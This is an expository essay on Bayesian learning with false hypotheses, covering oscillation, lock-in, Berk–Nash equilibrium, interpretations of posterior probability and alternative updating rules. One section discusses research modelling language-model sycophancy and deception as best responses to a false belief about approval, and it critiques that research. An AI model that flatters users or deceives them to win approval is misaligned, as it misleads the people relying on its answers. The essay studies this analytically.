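In the first case, the firm underestimates its customers' sensitivity to price. When it charges 6, it sells about 3 units, which is closer to the 2 that the intercept of 8 predicts. Under that intercept the best price is 4, but at 4 the firm sells about 7, which is closer to the 8 that the intercept of 12 predicts. Each price produces evidence for the hypothesis under which the other price is best, so the firm never settles on one. Since the log odds don't drift away in either direction, the opposing drifts of −4 and +4 must cancel over time, which means the firm must charge each price half the time. It earns an average of 28 at a price of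 4 and 18 at a price of 6, so its long-run average is 23.

In the second case, the firm overestimates its customers' sensitivity, and the sales at each price support the hypothesis that led the firm to charge it. A firm that starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses is equally likely to end up at either price. A price of 3 earns 13.5 a period and a price of 2 earns 11, so a firm that settles on 2 earns 2.5 less each period than it would at 3. Further sales figures make it more confident in the hypothesis that led it to choose 2.

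Dai and colleagues show that the direction of the slope error limits the possible outcomes. A firm that overestimates price sensitivity either locks in or finds that one intercept fits better at both prices. A firm can oscillate only if it underestimates price sensitivity and the true intercept lies in an intermediate range, which runs from 14 to 16 in the first case above. With a true intercept of 20, sales would exceed both predictions at both prices, and the firm would settle on 12.

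They describe endless oscillation as outside the Berk–Nash framework, because a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a resting point and these beliefs never settle. This is right about beliefs, but the equilibrium concept can still predict the firm's average behaviour. If 6 and 4 are the only possible prices, charging each half the time makes the two intercepts fit equally well, and a belief that gives the intercepts equal weight makes the two prices equally attractive. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium with the same price frequencies as the oscillating firm. It leaves out the firm's repeated swings from confidence in one intercept to confidence in the other.

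### The choice rule and the size of the class

The drifts in these examples depend on the true process and the hypotheses, not on the agent's choice rule, which only determines how often the agent takes each action at given weights. Dai and colleagues argue that any rule based on the weights that always leaves both actions possible would produce the same basic forces, toward the middle in one case and toward the extremes in the other. Thompson sampling makes the probability of an action equal to the weight of the hypothesis that recommends it, which lets them describe the dynamics so exactly.

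Other rules for choosing actions can still change the outcome. Suppose an agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of its two actions at random, so it takes the apparently worse action 15% of the time. Suppose also that a hypothesis gains an average of 1 in log odds when the agent takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, and loses an average of 9 when it takes the other. Even when the agent strongly believes the hypothesis, the average change in log odds per step is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5. Forced experiments would then prevent a lock-in that Thompson sampling allows, because Thompson sampling tries the other action less often as confidence grows.

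The number of hypotheses matters too. If the firm in the first pricing case allows any intercept and charges the price with the highest expected revenue, it can settle at a price of 5 and an intercept of 10. It then expects to sell 5 units, and on average it does. Dai and colleagues contrast their oscillating firm with earlier work in which such a firm always converges to its equilibrium. The two firms differ in both hypothesis class and choice rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. But a firm with only two intercepts could not settle at a price of 5 under any rule. The intercepts predict sales of 7 and 3 at that price, and a random deviation of one unit from the average of 5 multiplies the odds between them by about 55. A firm with a continuous range of intercepts can instead adjust its estimate slightly.

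Lock-in can disappear in the same way. In the second pricing case, a firm that allows any intercept has only one self-sustaining price, 2.5, so early luck no longer decides where it ends up. That price lies between the two where the firm with two hypotheses can get stuck. The firm still has the wrong slope, and its price is still below the best one, 3.75.

For larger finite classes, Dai and colleagues give conditions under which all the hypotheses remain under consideration and conditions under which some drop out. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some cases remain undecided. All the hypotheses can remain only if some mixture of them makes the drifts cancel. If the drifts are random, independent and equally likely to point either way, the probability that such a mixture exists is 2 to the power (1 − m) for m hypotheses, which is 50% for two hypotheses and 0.2% for ten.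 Dai and colleagues therefore expect an agent with many hypotheses to end up with one, or to oscillate among a few. In real classes, the hypotheses often share an error, as the firm's two intercepts share a false slope. Their drifts are then not independent, so real classes may behave differently.

### When learning makes matters worse

An agent can also converge steadily on a worse action than the one it started with. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed this for overconfident agents in *Unrealistic expectations and misguided learning* (2018). Their model includes, as a special case, Esponda and Pouzo's overconfident worker, who has an ability of 1 but is sure that it is 2. Output is still (ability + effort) × rate of return, with a true rate of 4. If the worker's payoff is output minus the square of effort, the best effort is half the rate.

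Suppose the worker starts out believing the correct rate and so chooses the best effort, 2. The resulting output leads the worker, as before, to infer a rate of only 3. The table assumes that the worker changes effort only after seeing enough output at the current level to infer a rate.

| Effort | Average output | Rate inferred | Output minus cost of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
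| 1.5 | 10 | 2.86 | 7.75 |
| 1.43 | 9.71 | 2.83 | 7.67 |
| 1.41 (limit) | 9.66 | 2.83 | 7.66 |

Each cut in effort makes the mistake about ability a larger part of the total, so the worker becomes more pessimistic about the rate and cuts effort again. The process stops at an effort of 1.41, where the worker's forecasts of output are exactly right. A worker who did not learn would have kept working at the best level. In Esponda and Pouzo's summary of the general result, the agent ends up farther from the best action, especially when mistakes are more harmful.

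In Esponda's 2008 model, a buyer falls into a similar trap without being overconfident. Suppose a used-car dealer posts a price, and owners sell if it is at least what their car is worth to them. Owners' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each car is worth 30 more to the dealer than to its owner. The dealer's most profitable price is 30, which buys cars worth 45 to the dealer on average. The dealer knows how many owners will accept each price but believes that the average quality of the cars on offer is the same at every price. If the average value were always 45, the best price would be half that, so the dealer cuts the price to 22.5. But a lower price attracts worse cars, so the average falls to 41.25, and the dealer cuts the price again. The price settles at 20, where the cars are worth 40 on average, which matches the dealer's belief.

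The same bias can help when other people are involved. In Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin's version of the worker's problem, there are two people, and each person's effort raises the other's output. Each would normally work less than is best for both, but a little overconfidence can make them work harder and leave them better off.

A tiny error can mislead an agent completely. Esponda and Pouzo describe a model by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii in which a person's only reason to make an effort is to learn about their own ability. The chance of success is effort × ability + a base rate. Suppose ability is either 0.3 or 0.6, and the truth is 0.3. The base rate is 0.25, but the person is sure that it is 0.2. At an effort of 0.5, the true chance of success is 0.40. Low ability predicts 0.35 and high ability predicts 0.50, so low ability fits better. But as the person becomes surer of low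 ability, they have less left to learn and make less effort. At an effort of 0.1, the true chance is 0.28, low ability predicts 0.23 and high ability predicts 0.26. High ability now fits better, so becoming surer of the truth leads the person to produce evidence against it.

High ability still fits better at any effort below about 0.17, so a belief in it can last. A smaller error about the base rate lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it, and effort falls below any threshold once the person is sure enough. Frick and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the highest possible ability whatever the truth is, even when the error is vanishingly small.

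### Patience and delay

The agents so far have ignored the value of information when choosing an action. An agent that plans ahead may accept a loss now to learn something useful, but Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack found in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (2017) that this can lead it into a trap rather than out of one. As Esponda and Pouzo report, a patient agent may always see some benefit in further experiments and so never settle, in a situation where a short-sighted agent would.

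A version of the coin example shows how this can happen. The coin is fair and nobody interferes with it. The agent can pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it calls the toss correctly, or it can sit out and not see the toss. When it gives equal weight to 0.25 and 0.75, it expects a call to be right 50% of the time, so it expects to lose an average of 10 cents a ticket. A short-sighted agent therefore sits out forever and learns nothing. An agent that is patient enough buys tickets because it expects some tosses to reveal which coin it has, after which it could gain an average of 15 cents a toss. Its beliefs oscillate instead, and whenever the weights return to even, the same reasoning leads it to keep buying. It loses an average of 10 cents a toss for as long as it plays.

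Patience doesn't change where the agent's behavior can settle if all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions it is taking. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the action frequencies converge in that case, they still converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent no longer expects those actions to teach it anything, so it has no reason to give up immediate payoff for information. In the coin example, the two hypotheses make different predictions about every toss, so the patient ticket-buyer always expects to learn more.

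False beliefs about time lags can also keep an agent from settling on an action. Suppose someone wants a shower at 40 degrees. The water's temperature equals the tap setting from one minute earlier, but the person thinks the tap works at once. They attribute any difference between the setting and the temperature to an offset in the plumbing that may drift from minute to minute. If they trust the thermometer completely, then under Bayes' rule their estimate of the current offset relies on the latest reading alone.

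| Minute | Setting | Water | Inferred offset | Next setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | −10 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | +10 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 40 | +10 | 30 |

Minute 7 repeats minute 1, and the cycle continues forever. Unlike the coin agent's oscillation, this cycle has a fixed period and needs no randomness. The false belief about the lag is not enough by itself to cause it. If the person thought that the offset never changed and averaged all the readings, the errors from raising and lowering the tap would cancel, and the setting would converge to 40.

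### Flattery as a best response

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models, starting with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Xu and colleagues argue that sycophancy, made-up facts and deception can be best responses to a false belief about what earns approval, and may therefore persist despite attempts to train them away.

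In their sycophancy model, the agent can either agree with a mistaken user or honestly correct them. Each hypothesis has a single parameter, θ. Agreement wins approval with probability θ, and honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. The agent therefore cannot represent a world where users usually approve of both.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable responses and 90% of honest ones. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and expects honesty to win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest estimates θ at 0.1 and stays honest. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria, although honesty wins approval much more often. If the approval rates are instead 20% and 40%, an agent that always agrees comes to expect 80% approval for honesty, and one that is always honest comes to expect 60% approval for agreement, so the agent keeps switching between the two.

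To cover such cycles, Xu and colleagues use Berk–Nash rationalizability, which Esponda and Pouzo developed in 2025. It starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that are not best under any belief the remaining actions could produce. Any action the agent takes infinitely often is never removed. In the sycophancy model, only honesty remains if users approve of it more than half the time and approve of agreement less than half the time. An agent that could represent the two approval rates separately would be honest whenever honesty had the higher rate.

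The deduction is valid but depends on the assumed class of hypotheses. Xu and colleagues chose the single scale as a simple, representative case of misspecification, rather than deriving it from how language models work. The thresholds of one half come from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1. If the agent believed that they added up to 1.2, both thresholds would be 0.6. A false class could therefore make sycophancy persist, but the result does not establish that this is why language models flatter their users. The claim that such failures are "structural necessities" is much stronger than the deduction supports.

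Xu and colleagues also ran behavioural experiments on models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They varied the rewards, mapped where each behaviour appeared, and report that the maps match their predictions. They also report that safe behaviour occupied narrow regions with sharp boundaries, and that increasing the reward for it did not steadily make it more common. They conclude that the experiments rule out standard equilibrium models, in which agents correctly understand the consequences of their actions. They recommend designing an AI model's internal beliefs so that it cannot justify unsafe behaviour, rather than relying on adjusting rewards.

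Such a match would be evidence against an agent that takes the action with the higher approval rate. It would be much weaker evidence for the proposed false belief, because a simpler rule makes the same predictions about sycophancy. Under this rule, an agent with no beliefs about its users repeats a response if it wins approval more than half the time and otherwise switches to the other one. The agent locks in on either response when both approval rates are above one half, alternates when both are below, and settles on the better response when only one is above. These are the same four regions with the same boundaries. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would have to measure how much approval a model expects for the response it has not been giving. On Xu and colleagues' theory, a model that wins approval for 60% of its flattery should expect approval for only 40% of its honest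 answers, whereas the simpler rule involves no such expectation.

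## What the probability of a false hypothesis means

The firms, workers and coin-watchers described so far do not know that all their hypotheses are false, but scientists usually know that theirs are. A meteorologist may model the top wind speed in a tropical storm as a constant times a power of the drop in air pressure, plus random error. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, points out that this formula rests on physically impossible assumptions, so every choice of constants gives a false hypothesis. The meteorologist still assigns prior probabilities to the possible values of the constants and updates those probabilities using storm records. Vassend calls the question of what such probabilities mean the "interpretive problem".

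Suppose the agent with the 0.25 and 0.75 coins learns that the coin is neither. Three claims then conflict:

- The probability of a hypothesis is the agent's confidence that it is true.
- The agent is certain that both hypotheses are false.
- The agent gives both hypotheses positive probability.

If the agent is certain that a hypothesis is false, the axioms of probability require it to give that hypothesis a probability of zero. Updating cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent that obeyed the axioms could learn nothing from its two hypotheses. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, sets out a similar trilemma. He gives up the claim that the probability of a hypothesis is the degree of belief that it is true, because scientists can hardly do without idealised models or without probabilities for them.

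Some simple solutions fail. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder proposed in 2013 that statisticians should state only odds, since models are neither true nor false. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models are just as hard to interpret. Adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't help either, because an agent that is sure its other hypotheses are false must give the catch-all a probability of 1. Another option is to treat the probability as confidence that a hypothesis is approximately true, but Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, found it hard to reconcile this with Bayesianism. One difficulty is that a coin's chance of heads can be approximately 0.49 and also approximately 0.51, so the probabilities of these two hypotheses need not add up to 1.

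### The probability of being closest to the truth

Vassend proposes that the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is the hypothesis in the class closest to the truth. This interpretation requires a measure of closeness, and the right measure depends on the agent's purpose.

Suppose the meteorologist fits straight lines to the storm data for an engineer whose building must withstand strong winds. A sensible measure of how close a line is to the truth is its largest error over the relevant range of pressures. If the engineer knows that wind speed changes slowly with pressure, and knows the speed at one end of the range, certain steep lines cannot be the closest and should get zero probability. If only a line's smallest error mattered, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect. Steep lines should then get more prior probability, because they are more likely to cross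 it. Vassend concludes that an agent's goals partly determine which probabilities are rational, whereas in standard decision theory goals affect only the utilities.

Bayes' rule does not depend on the chosen measure. In another paper, *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics* (2018), Vassend shows that with normally distributed errors and plenty of data, the data are most probable under the line with the smallest average squared error. Barring a coincidence, this is not the line with the smallest maximum error, so the engineer will never arrive at the line needed for the building by collecting more storm records.

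"Best predictor", like "closest to the truth", depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.49 and 0.9. The 0.49 hypothesis has the lower KL divergence, 0.024 against 0.311, so it gains all the weight. But an agent using it to call each toss would call tails and be wrong 60% of the time. With the 0.9 hypothesis, the agent would call heads and be wrong 40% of the time. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* examines failures in problems of this kind, where the learner has to choose a category. It argues that misspecification is very hard to avoid in these problems, since the modeller often has no idea what process produces the noise.

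If closeness means low KL divergence, Berk's theorem implies that a unique closest hypothesis eventually gets nearly all the weight. The weights along the way are still not probabilities of being closest. The claim "0.75 is closer to the truth than 0.25" is true of every coin with a heads probability above 0.5. It gives the data no probability until the agent decides how likely each of those coins is. Suppose the agent considers all heads probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Given the claim, the first toss then lands heads with probability 0.75, which happens to match the hypothesis. But after one head, the probability of another is 0.78, because the first head is evidence for the more biased coins. Under the 0.75 hypothesis it is still 0.75. The two calculations soon give very different results:

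| Heads in 100 tosses | Weight on 0.75 when the class is 0.25 and 0.75 | Probability that 0.75 is closer, if all coins were equally likely at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 52 | 98.8% | 65% |
| 55 | 99.998% | 84% |
| 60 | all but 1 part in 3.5 billion | 98% |

Only an agent with a prior over every coin can calculate the right-hand column, and that agent does not need the two-coin class. The meteorologist, for example, has no list of every possible relationship between pressure and wind speed, and so has no comparable prior.

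Vassend uses this difficulty to reject a related proposal, that the agent assign probabilities to statements of the form "this hypothesis is the best". Such a statement makes no prediction about the data, so Bayes' rule can't be applied to it. Vassend instead attaches the probability to the hypothesis itself, which does make predictions, and interprets it as a "complex epistemic attitude" toward the hypothesis. This makes Bayes' rule usable, but it doesn't show that the result is the probability of being closest. After 52 heads, the rule still gives 0.75 a probability of 98.8%, although an agent that began with no idea of the coin's bias should be only 65% confident that 0.75 is closer. Vassend concedes that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule depend on the standard interpretation of probability, and that a different rule may sometimes be rational under the new one.

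The mismatch is worse when the coin is fair. An agent that knows the coin is fair knows that the two hypotheses tie for closest to the truth. Vassend's revised axioms require probabilities to add up only when at most one hypothesis can be closest, so each hypothesis here gets a probability of 1. Bayes' rule instead drives one hypothesis's weight toward 1 and the other's toward 0. If the agent doesn't know that the coin is fair and starts by treating every bias as equally likely, its probability that 0.75 is closer is about equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1 after a long run. The agent gives one of the two hypotheses a probability above 99% of being closer in only about 2% of runs, whereas under Bayes' rule with the two-coin class, one of them nearly always has that much weight.

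### Supposing that the class contains the truth

Sprenger reads every probability in a Bayesian analysis as hypothetical, meaning the confidence the agent would have if it supposed that one of the hypotheses in its class was true. People already reason like this about dice. The chance of two sixes in two rolls of a fair die is 1/36, even if no real die is perfectly fair. To find the probability of some data under a hypothesis, the agent supposes that the hypothesis is true and sets its confidence to the chance the data would then have. Bayes' rule works as usual within the supposition. The supposition doesn't fix the prior, which Sprenger considers an advantage because it leaves room for different schools of Bayesians.

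The tie is not a problem on this reading. If the coin had to be one of the two, 52 heads in 100 tosses would make 0.75 more likely by 81 to 1. That conclusion can be right even though neither hypothesis is closer to the truth, and the opposite conclusion can be right when later tosses reverse the odds. It remains unclear how these conclusions apply to the actual coin.

Dethier (2023) argues in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models* that Sprenger conflates two kinds of supposition. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" adds a supposition to what we already know, including the fact that someone shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" allows the supposition to override what we know. The same evidence can be probable on one kind of supposition and improbable on the other. If humans are not responsible for climate change, something else is, so we should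 expect signs of another cause, such as a large increase in the sun's output. But if humans *had not been* responsible, there would probably have been no climate change and no such signs.

Bayes' rule uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which keep what the agent knows. Sprenger's supposition that the class contains a true hypothesis has to overrule that knowledge, because the agent knows that every hypothesis in the class is false. Dethier considers whether Sprenger could keep all background knowledge instead, but then the supposition produces a contradiction. If Sprenger lets the supposition overrule that knowledge, the probabilities describe what we would believe in worlds that are not actual, and it is unclear why this should matter to the confirmation of hypotheses in the actual world.

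This is a serious objection to any claim that the model's probabilities should fix our actual beliefs. It is less serious for supposition as an account of what those probabilities mean, and Sprenger claims little more than that when he turns to practice. He compares a Bayesian model to an engineer's calculation of a cannonball's path, which ignores air resistance, so the engineer must correct it by experience and judgement. Dethier replies that how well a particular model matches its target is then what justifies relying on it, so it is not clear why Sprenger needs the argument from supposition.

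Vassend maintains that supposition and closeness are equivalent, because the hypothesis closest to the truth is the one that is true in the nearest possible world where the class contains the truth. Ilkka Niiniluoto replied in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022) that the intuition is basically correct but the technical details need correcting. The equivalence depends on a ranking of possible worlds by similarity, which Sprenger allows but does not require. With such a ranking, the worlds of the 0.25 coin and the 0.75 coin are equally near to a world with a fair coin, so the puzzle about ties returns.

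### Weights in a device that someone else checks

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, distinguish the Bayesian agent from the statistician who uses it, and compare them to an employee and an employer whose interests may differ. The agent is a fiction, nowadays often a piece of software, that has a prior and learns only by Bayes' rule. It assigns probability 1 to its class of models containing the truth. Most statisticians do not believe their models, so their own prior confidence in the whole class "is not 1 but 0". The prior therefore serves to keep the estimates from fitting noise in the data, much like the penalties that non-Bayesian methods place on extreme estimates, rather than to record what the statistician believes.

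Their example is a study of income and voting in American states. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in all of them. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. Gelman and his co-workers then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. They used Bayesian methods to fit a model detailed enough to cover states with few survey respondents, and made their discovery by checking the model against the data.

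On this account, a weight of 98.8% on the 0.75 coin means little until the class of hypotheses has passed a check against the data. The class fails because both hypotheses predict a far less even split than the observed 52 to 48. The statistician rejects both without comparing them, so the tie between them does not matter.

The meaning of the weights is less clear if a class passes. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) suggests that a researcher can temporarily interpret them as if the model were true, while remembering that many other models also fit the data. This interpretation is close to Sprenger's supposition. The paper also identifies a weakness in treating the prior as a testable assumption, since a typical study contains only one draw from the prior, which nobody observes directly. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe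 Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

A result that *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* attributes mainly to Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) describes more exactly what the device does. Of all possible ways to distribute weight over the hypotheses, Bayes' rule picks the one that minimises

average log loss of the hypotheses + KL divergence of the new weights from the prior

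The average uses the new weights. The formula does not require any hypothesis to be true, so Bayes' rule is still justified when every hypothesis in the class is false, if one accepts that the formula gives the right quantity to minimise.

The coin example gives a reason not to accept it. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, equal weights on the two coins score 83.70. This is the average of the two hypotheses' losses, with no penalty added because equal weights match the prior. The Bayesian weights get a lower, and therefore better, score of 82.18. Yet keeping equal weights would have given much better forecasts. The criterion counts each hypothesis's errors separately, so it does not account for errors that cancel out when the forecasts are combined.

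### Honest belief about a small world

One could instead keep the first of the three claims and say that the probabilities are sincere beliefs about a small world in Savage's sense. This works if the small world only leaves out details, but the agent with two coins has left out the truth about the tosses.

The agent could also set aside its knowledge that the coin is neither of the two. Vassend mentions a similar suggestion from a referee and asks which parts of its knowledge an agent may ignore. If it may ignore whatever conflicts with the class, the small world is the same as Sprenger's supposition.

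### Acting on the posterior

After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the agent with two coins would pay up to 74 cents for a ticket that is worth 50. Only the small-world reading directly justifies the purchase, because it treats the posterior as a belief about the actual tosses, but this reading applies only if the small world doesn't exclude the truth. The closeness reading doesn't determine a price for the ticket, because the true probability of heads could be 0.51 even if the agent were certain that 0.75 was the closer hypothesis. Sprenger says explicitly that a posterior does not commit anyone to bets at the corresponding odds, only to the bets they would accept if the class contained the truth. For Gelman and Shalizi, a class must first pass checks for the errors that would spoil the inference in question, and even then they claim only that reasoning from the model becomes more credible.

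For some decisions, the agent needs to know only which hypothesis is closer to the truth and doesn't need to set a price. Suppose that the agent has to set a forecasting device to either 0.25 or 0.75 and will be scored by log loss on every later toss. The setting with the lower KL divergence from the coin's true distribution has the lower expected loss, so the closeness reading suits this decision. If the coin is fair, both settings have the same expected loss, and false certainty about which is better does no harm. It can do harm if the agent could pay to investigate the coin further, because an agent with 98.8% of its weight on one hypothesis expects to gain very little from more evidence.

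A larger class of hypotheses that includes the truth would remove the original contradiction, but its posterior can still mislead. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) discusses the false confidence theorem, which Balch, Martin and Ferson published in 2019. Under this theorem, if the truth is one fixed value and the prior spreads its weight more widely, some false claims will frequently receive high posterior probability. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, starting with a prior spread evenly over all heads probabilities. However 100 tosses land, the agent will be at least 99.8% sure of the false claim that the heads probability lies outside the range from 0.4999 to 0.5001.

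Larger classes also make it harder to state a prior that represents the agent's beliefs. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) notes that a class has to cover essentially all probability distributions to be safe from misspecification, and that few people could say what they believe about so many distributions. If the prior does not represent the agent's beliefs, the posterior probably doesn't either, except perhaps when the sample is very large.

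## Other ways of updating on the same hypotheses

Equal weights on the 0.25 and 0.75 hypotheses give the correct forecast for a fair coin, but Bayes' rule does not keep the weights equal. The agent could therefore do much better with the same hypotheses if it used another rule to set the weights. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have proposed several such rules. Most react less strongly to data than Bayes' rule does, but only some stop the agent from swinging between the two hypotheses.

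### Tempering

The simplest change is to raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data under the hypothesis)^η

Raising the likelihood to a power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a power of 0.5, 52 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 9 to 1 for the 0.75 coin, instead of the 81 to 1 under Bayes' rule.

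The best-known case for tempering comes from a regression problem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated an agent that predicts a quantity Y from up to 50 other quantities. Each of its hypotheses makes Y a weighted sum of some of these, plus a random error with the same variance for every observation. Y is actually 0.1 times the sum of the first four quantities, plus an error whose variance differs between observations. Half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, are "easy", with Y and all the other quantities exactly zero. The rest have an error variance of 1/20.

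Every hypothesis is therefore false, but one has the right four coefficients and the right average error variance, 1/40. It has the smallest KL divergence in the class and predicts Y best. But Bayes' rule moved weight to hypotheses that used more and more irrelevant quantities, and the agent's predictions of Y were poor and overconfident. The predictions recovered only with very large samples, and needed even larger ones when the agent could use 100 quantities instead of 50. When the error variance was constant, the extra quantities did no harm.

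The trouble comes from averaging, which would have helped the agent with two coins. A forecast that is very sure of zero at the easy points has a very low log loss there. No single hypothesis can be surer at those points than elsewhere, but a mixture of bad hypotheses can, because they nearly agree where all the quantities are zero and disagree everywhere else. The mixture imitates the uneven error, although each hypothesis in it has the wrong coefficients. For roughly the first 100 observations of one run, the agent's total log loss was lower than that of the best hypothesis. At about the 90th, the gap was so large that its probability under the agent's own beliefs was less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

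A low enough power prevents it, and there is a test for "low enough". Take the true probability of each outcome and multiply it by

(probability under a given hypothesis ÷ probability under the best-fitting one)^η

If these products add up to at most 1 for every hypothesis in the class, tempering is equivalent to using Bayes' rule on a different class that contains the truth. The weight then goes to the best-fitting hypothesis under the usual conditions for learning a true one. For a fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, of which 0.6 fits best, the sum for 0.3 is 1.125 at a power of 1 and 0.998 at a power of 0.3. Any power up to about 0.34 passes. (Bayes' rule also settles on 0.6 here, so passing the test is sufficient but not necessary.)

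The right power η depends on the true process, so the agent has to estimate it. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a list of powers, which in these experiments were 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256. For each power, it goes through the data in order. It computes the tempered weights before each observation, then averages the hypotheses' separate log losses on that observation under those weights and adds the result to a running total. It picks the power with the lowest total. Adding up the log loss of the averaged forecast instead would not work, because hypercompression makes that loss low exactly when the weights are bad. Putting a prior on η and learning it by Bayes' rule fails for the same reason.

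In an example with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations to reach the same accuracy as it did when the error variance was constant, which is reasonable because half the observations carried almost no information. When the class of hypotheses was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

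None of this helps with the tied coins. Comparing 0.25 with 0.75 gives a sum of (3^η + 3^−η) ÷ 2, which exceeds 1 at every power above zero. SafeBayes provides no basis for choosing a power either, since both hypotheses lose 0.837 per toss on average and so does any weighted average of their losses. With a fixed power, the log odds move in smaller steps but still follow a random walk. At a power of 0.1, the swings take 100 times as many tosses to reach the same size. The chance that neither coin has 99% of the weight is 32% after 10,000 tosses, compared with 4% under Bayes' rule, but it falls to 3% after a million. A shrinking power can end the oscillation, but the log odds then settle at an arbitrary value. If the nth toss counts with power 1/n, they converge to a random number that depends mostly on the first few tosses.

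Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* describes other limits of SafeBayes. The power it selects can depend on the order of the data, even when that order is meaningless. The main proof assumes a fixed limit on how much more probable an outcome can be under one hypothesis than under another, and it covers an average of all the successive posteriors instead of the latest one. An agent that cares only about log loss does not need SafeBayes, because hypercompression lowers its log loss. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the theory to a broad family of regression models and shows that certain powers other than 1 lead to the best approximation even when the assumptions about noise are badly wrong, as long as extreme values are rare enough.

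Tempering belongs to a wider family, the generalised Bayes of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, in which any measure of loss can replace log loss:

new weight ∝ prior weight × e^(−η × total loss)

Generalised Bayes lets the agent learn what it needs for a particular decision. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Bayes' rule favours a hypothesis of 0.49 over one of 0.9, although 0.9 predicts more tosses correctly. If the loss is the number of wrong predictions and η is 1, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses generalised Bayes favours 0.9 by about 485 million to 1 (e^20). But there is no natural way to weigh a wrong prediction against a prior probability, so someone has to choose η, and with η at 0.1 the odds would be only about 7 to 1. An agent with several unrelated goals may also need a different set of weights for each. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of a forecaster who wants both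 the smallest squared error, which calls for the mean, and the smallest absolute error, which calls for the median. They leave open how one posterior could serve both goals.

### Averaging over resampled data

Oelrich and colleagues resampled published datasets to expose unstable posteriors. Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller made resampling part of the updating rule. Their method draws many new datasets of the original size from the observations, with replacement, computes the ordinary posterior for each, and averages the results:

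new weight = average, over resampled datasets, of the Bayesian weight

Suppose the agent has seen 52 heads in 100 tosses. Some resampled datasets will contain 57 heads and make it nearly certain of 0.75, while others will contain 46 and make it nearly certain of 0.25. The average weight on 0.75 is about 65%, compared with 98.8% without resampling. For 55 heads the average is 84%, and for 60 heads it is 98%. Someone who began by considering every possible bias equally likely would assign almost exactly these probabilities to 0.75 being the closer hypothesis. Resampling therefore gives the agent a sensible level of confidence about which hypothesis is closer, without requiring a prior over every possible bias.

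Averaging does not make beliefs converge. After many tosses of a fair coin, the averaged weight is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Along a single sequence of tosses, it still approaches both 0 and 1 again and again.

The agent also has to compute dozens of posteriors instead of one, and it learns more slowly when one of its hypotheses is true. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, a typical result for a coin whose probability of heads is 0.75, the averaged weight on the 0.75 hypothesis is 98.8%, while Bayes' rule gives 99.998%.

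### Weights for a combined forecast

Stacking drops the question of which hypothesis is true or closest. It chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast perform best on the data:

weights = those that maximise the sum of log(weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities for each observation)

Scoring candidate models with adjustable parameters on the data used to fit them would favour the most flexible ones. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, who adapted stacking to Bayesian models, therefore score each model's forecast of each observation after fitting the model to all the other observations.

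Because the two coin hypotheses have no parameters to fit, the best combined forecast is simply the observed share of heads, s, provided that s lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The weight on 0.75 is then 2s − 0.5, which is 54% after 52 heads in 100 tosses. The weight approaches one half as s does. Its standard deviation is 10 percentage points after 100 tosses and 1 point after 10,000.

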